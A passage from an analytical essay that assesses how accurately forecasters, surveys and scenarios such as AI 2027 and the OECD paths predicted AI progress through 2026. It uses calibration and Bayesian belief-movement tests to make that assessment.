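Forecasts of the 80% time horizon fared similarly. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, that was already within the range of the medians, with more than seven months left in the year. The longest horizon had doubled in under three weeks, and forecasters had expected that to take until December, but METR's measurement error is large enough to make the comparison uncertain.

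One forecast with a published interval concerned ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best system by 0.017 points on the Brier score and that AI systems had improved by 0.015 points in a year. Extending this trend gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that parity had likely arrived, four months before the central date and well inside the interval.

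That is only one success for the interval, and "parity" here means that the data don't show a clear difference. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, also objects that forecasters receive the current market price on some of the questions. None of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price by August, after adjusting for the number tested. A system could therefore do well on those questions by staying close to the market price.

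### Forecasters who were not too slow

Not everyone underestimated AI progress. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the outcomes:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
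| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These errors include both overestimates and underestimates. The largest underestimate, for revenue, was partly due to an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

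The forecasters were unusual because half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later did about equally well on the survey's questions. People with very different views of the 2030s could therefore forecast 2025 well.

The survey's respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise the risk ratings of its own systems. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Treated as one person's forecasts, these medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence, because one company made all three decisions.

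### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares how several groups of forecasters did over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He judges that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

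Todd took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and also scored himself:

| Measure | His forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9 | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026 |

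He gives the LiveCodeBench Pro result as 53% and the institute gives it as 33%, both well above his forecast. He also predicted how many work tasks people would do with AI's help, and the outcome fell within his interval. By his count, three of his five forecasts fell within their intervals and two predicted far too little progress.

He doesn't state what probability he meant the intervals to have. Three hits out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would get with 50% intervals, but with 90% intervals such a forecaster would miss two or more only 8% of the time. The count is provisional, because the time horizon and revenue could still end the year outside his ranges.

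Todd says he missed mainly because he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024. When he made those forecasts, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress would continue, but it did. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are therefore largely the same mistake. A median between two trends can be reasonable if the interval around it includes both, but his intervals were apparently too narrow to include the faster one.

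The comparison also depends on who made the forecasts and when. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was higher than most. Yet the AI Digest's respondents, who had started earlier, predicted 40% for the end of 2025, almost exactly the actual score. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title describes the groups he looked at better than it describes all forecasters.

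The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off". But events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, so this result alone can't show that his estimate was unreasonable.

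People who expected faster progress also made mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and another person's offer to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would arrive by the end of that year. Neither prediction came true. A comparison limited to a few institutions' surveys leaves out many failed predictions like these.

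### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by estimating how fast each quantity was changing in the real world compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so OpenAI's value grew at about one third of the scenario's pace.

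Overall, the group put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the scenario's 85%. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario had them three to nine months apart.

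The 65% is an average over categories of predictions. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The group averaged over categories because it considers computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI systems can do. That choice is reasonable, but the group made it after the results were in. It later raised its estimate for 2025 to about 75%, and in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%.

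The time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against a corrected version of the model's curve, which is the better test of the model's assumptions. Measured against the graph the group had published, which contained an error, the figure was 0.66. This second comparison is the better test of what readers were told to expect.

None of these figures measures calibration, because the scenario doesn't give a range of outcomes. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was about a year later. If AGI arrives roughly two and a half years after publication in the scenario, a one-year delay corresponds to about 70% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo,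 the lead author, therefore already expected slower progress than the scenario describes.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as remarkably accurate, with a few misses. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and AI propaganda did not increase as he expected. The scenario is famous because its predictions did well, so it is poor evidence about how accurate detailed AI stories usually are.

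### Revisions as a second test

Forecasts of AGI can't yet have a coverage score, but their revisions contain some evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much people change their minds with how much certainty they gain. If p is the probability of an event, they define

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

movement = the sum of all squared changes in p

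If a forecaster always updates by Bayes's rule, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so the total movement expected at the start equals the initial uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads is initially 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

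A single series of forecasts can exceed its expected movement by chance. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total above 2.07 is inconsistent with Bayesian updating at the usual 95% level, and they think the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. A forecaster who kept switching between 50% and 80% would pass 1.31 after 15 switches and 2.07 after 24. The test is much stronger for large groups. Forecasts by over 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified.

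For a date or another number, the forecaster's expected value replaces the probability, and variance replaces uncertainty. If her standard deviation for the arrival of AGI is 10 years, her squared revisions should add up to 100 on average by the time it arrives. Four five-year revisions would total 100. With a standard deviation of 3 years, the expected total is only 9, and a single five-year revision contributes 25. No series of revisions can prove her inconsistent if she never states a range.

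In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale that compares technologies. The average expected level rose by only 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but many individuals moved further, with 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one. As a rough calculation, the average squared revision was therefore at least 0.26. Consistent forecasters should have reduced their variance by about the same amount, yet the experts' average distribution in 2026 still had a variance of roughly 1. Either the panellists learned a lot in nine months or some of the movement was noise.

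### Moving AGI dates

The median AGI date on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to the early 2030s, then moved somewhat later over 2025 and 2026. A 37-year drop would be consistent with an initial standard deviation of 37 years if it happened in one step, or only about 12 years if it happened in ten equal steps. Many people could honestly have been that uncertain in 2020, so the size of the change doesn't show that forecasters were inconsistent. A long run of changes in the same direction is more suspicious, because a consistent forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now.

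The move to a later date may not reflect disappointing news. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always the same number of years away, so it moves one year later for every year without AGI. Most forecasters' medians would move by less than that, but some movement is normal.

There are two further reasons to apply the test loosely here. Augenblick and Rabin's result is about expected values and may not hold for medians. Also, different people forecast on Metaculus at different times, so its median can move even if nobody changes their mind.

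In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland changed his median for the Automated Coder from mid-2032 to January 2030, a squared revision of about 6. In December, he gave a one-in-ten chance to dates after 2085, which implies a variance of more than 200, so his revision was small compared with his stated uncertainty.

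Kokotajlo's ranges imply a limit on how much he should expect to revise his forecasts. Early in 2026, his median for full coding automation was 2029. By August, his median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. If that distribution is roughly normal, its variance is about 1.6 years squared, and he should expect the squares of his later revisions to add up to no more than that. Another revision of 18 months would contribute 2.25 by itself. One such revision could be bad luck, but two or three would suggest that his range was too narrow. Mistakes in the model don't excuse large revisions, because a complete range would also allow for those mistakes.

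### Can a scenario fail?

A scenario without a probability can fail if events rule out the future it describes, or if it belongs to a set meant to cover the plausible outcomes and events fall outside the whole set. It doesn't fail just because something else happens.

AI Disappoints, one of the UK Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, described AI systems in 2030 that were only modestly better than those of 2023. At the growth rate METR measured for that period, time horizons increased about 250-fold between spring 2023 and early 2026. The scenario's account of capability is therefore out of date, although businesses could still find AI disappointing. None of the office's 2026 scenarios has progress that slow. It is too early to tell whether the rest of the 2023 set is right about conditions in 2030, including access and geopolitics.

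The OECD's stalling class failed faster, on both the 50% horizon mentioned earlier and the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon was to stop at 52 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview reached more than three times that in May 2026, seven months after the OECD's evidence ended. Halving METR's figure to allow for measurement error still leaves 93 minutes.

On this measure, the other three classes also missed what happened in the first seven months of the forecast. All of them start with a doubling time of seven months, so their paths had hardly begun to separate by May 2026 and also reach only about 52 minutes that month. Even the accelerating path doesn't reach three hours until spring 2027.

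That miss doesn't rule out the slowing or continuing class, because their horizons for 2030, about 11 and 110 hours, are still well above the current one. If progress slowed sharply from now on, the slowing class could still be right about 2030 despite being wrong about 2026. The miss does count against the paths the OECD drew, and it shows that four contrasting scenarios can span a narrower near-term range than a single forecaster's 90% interval.
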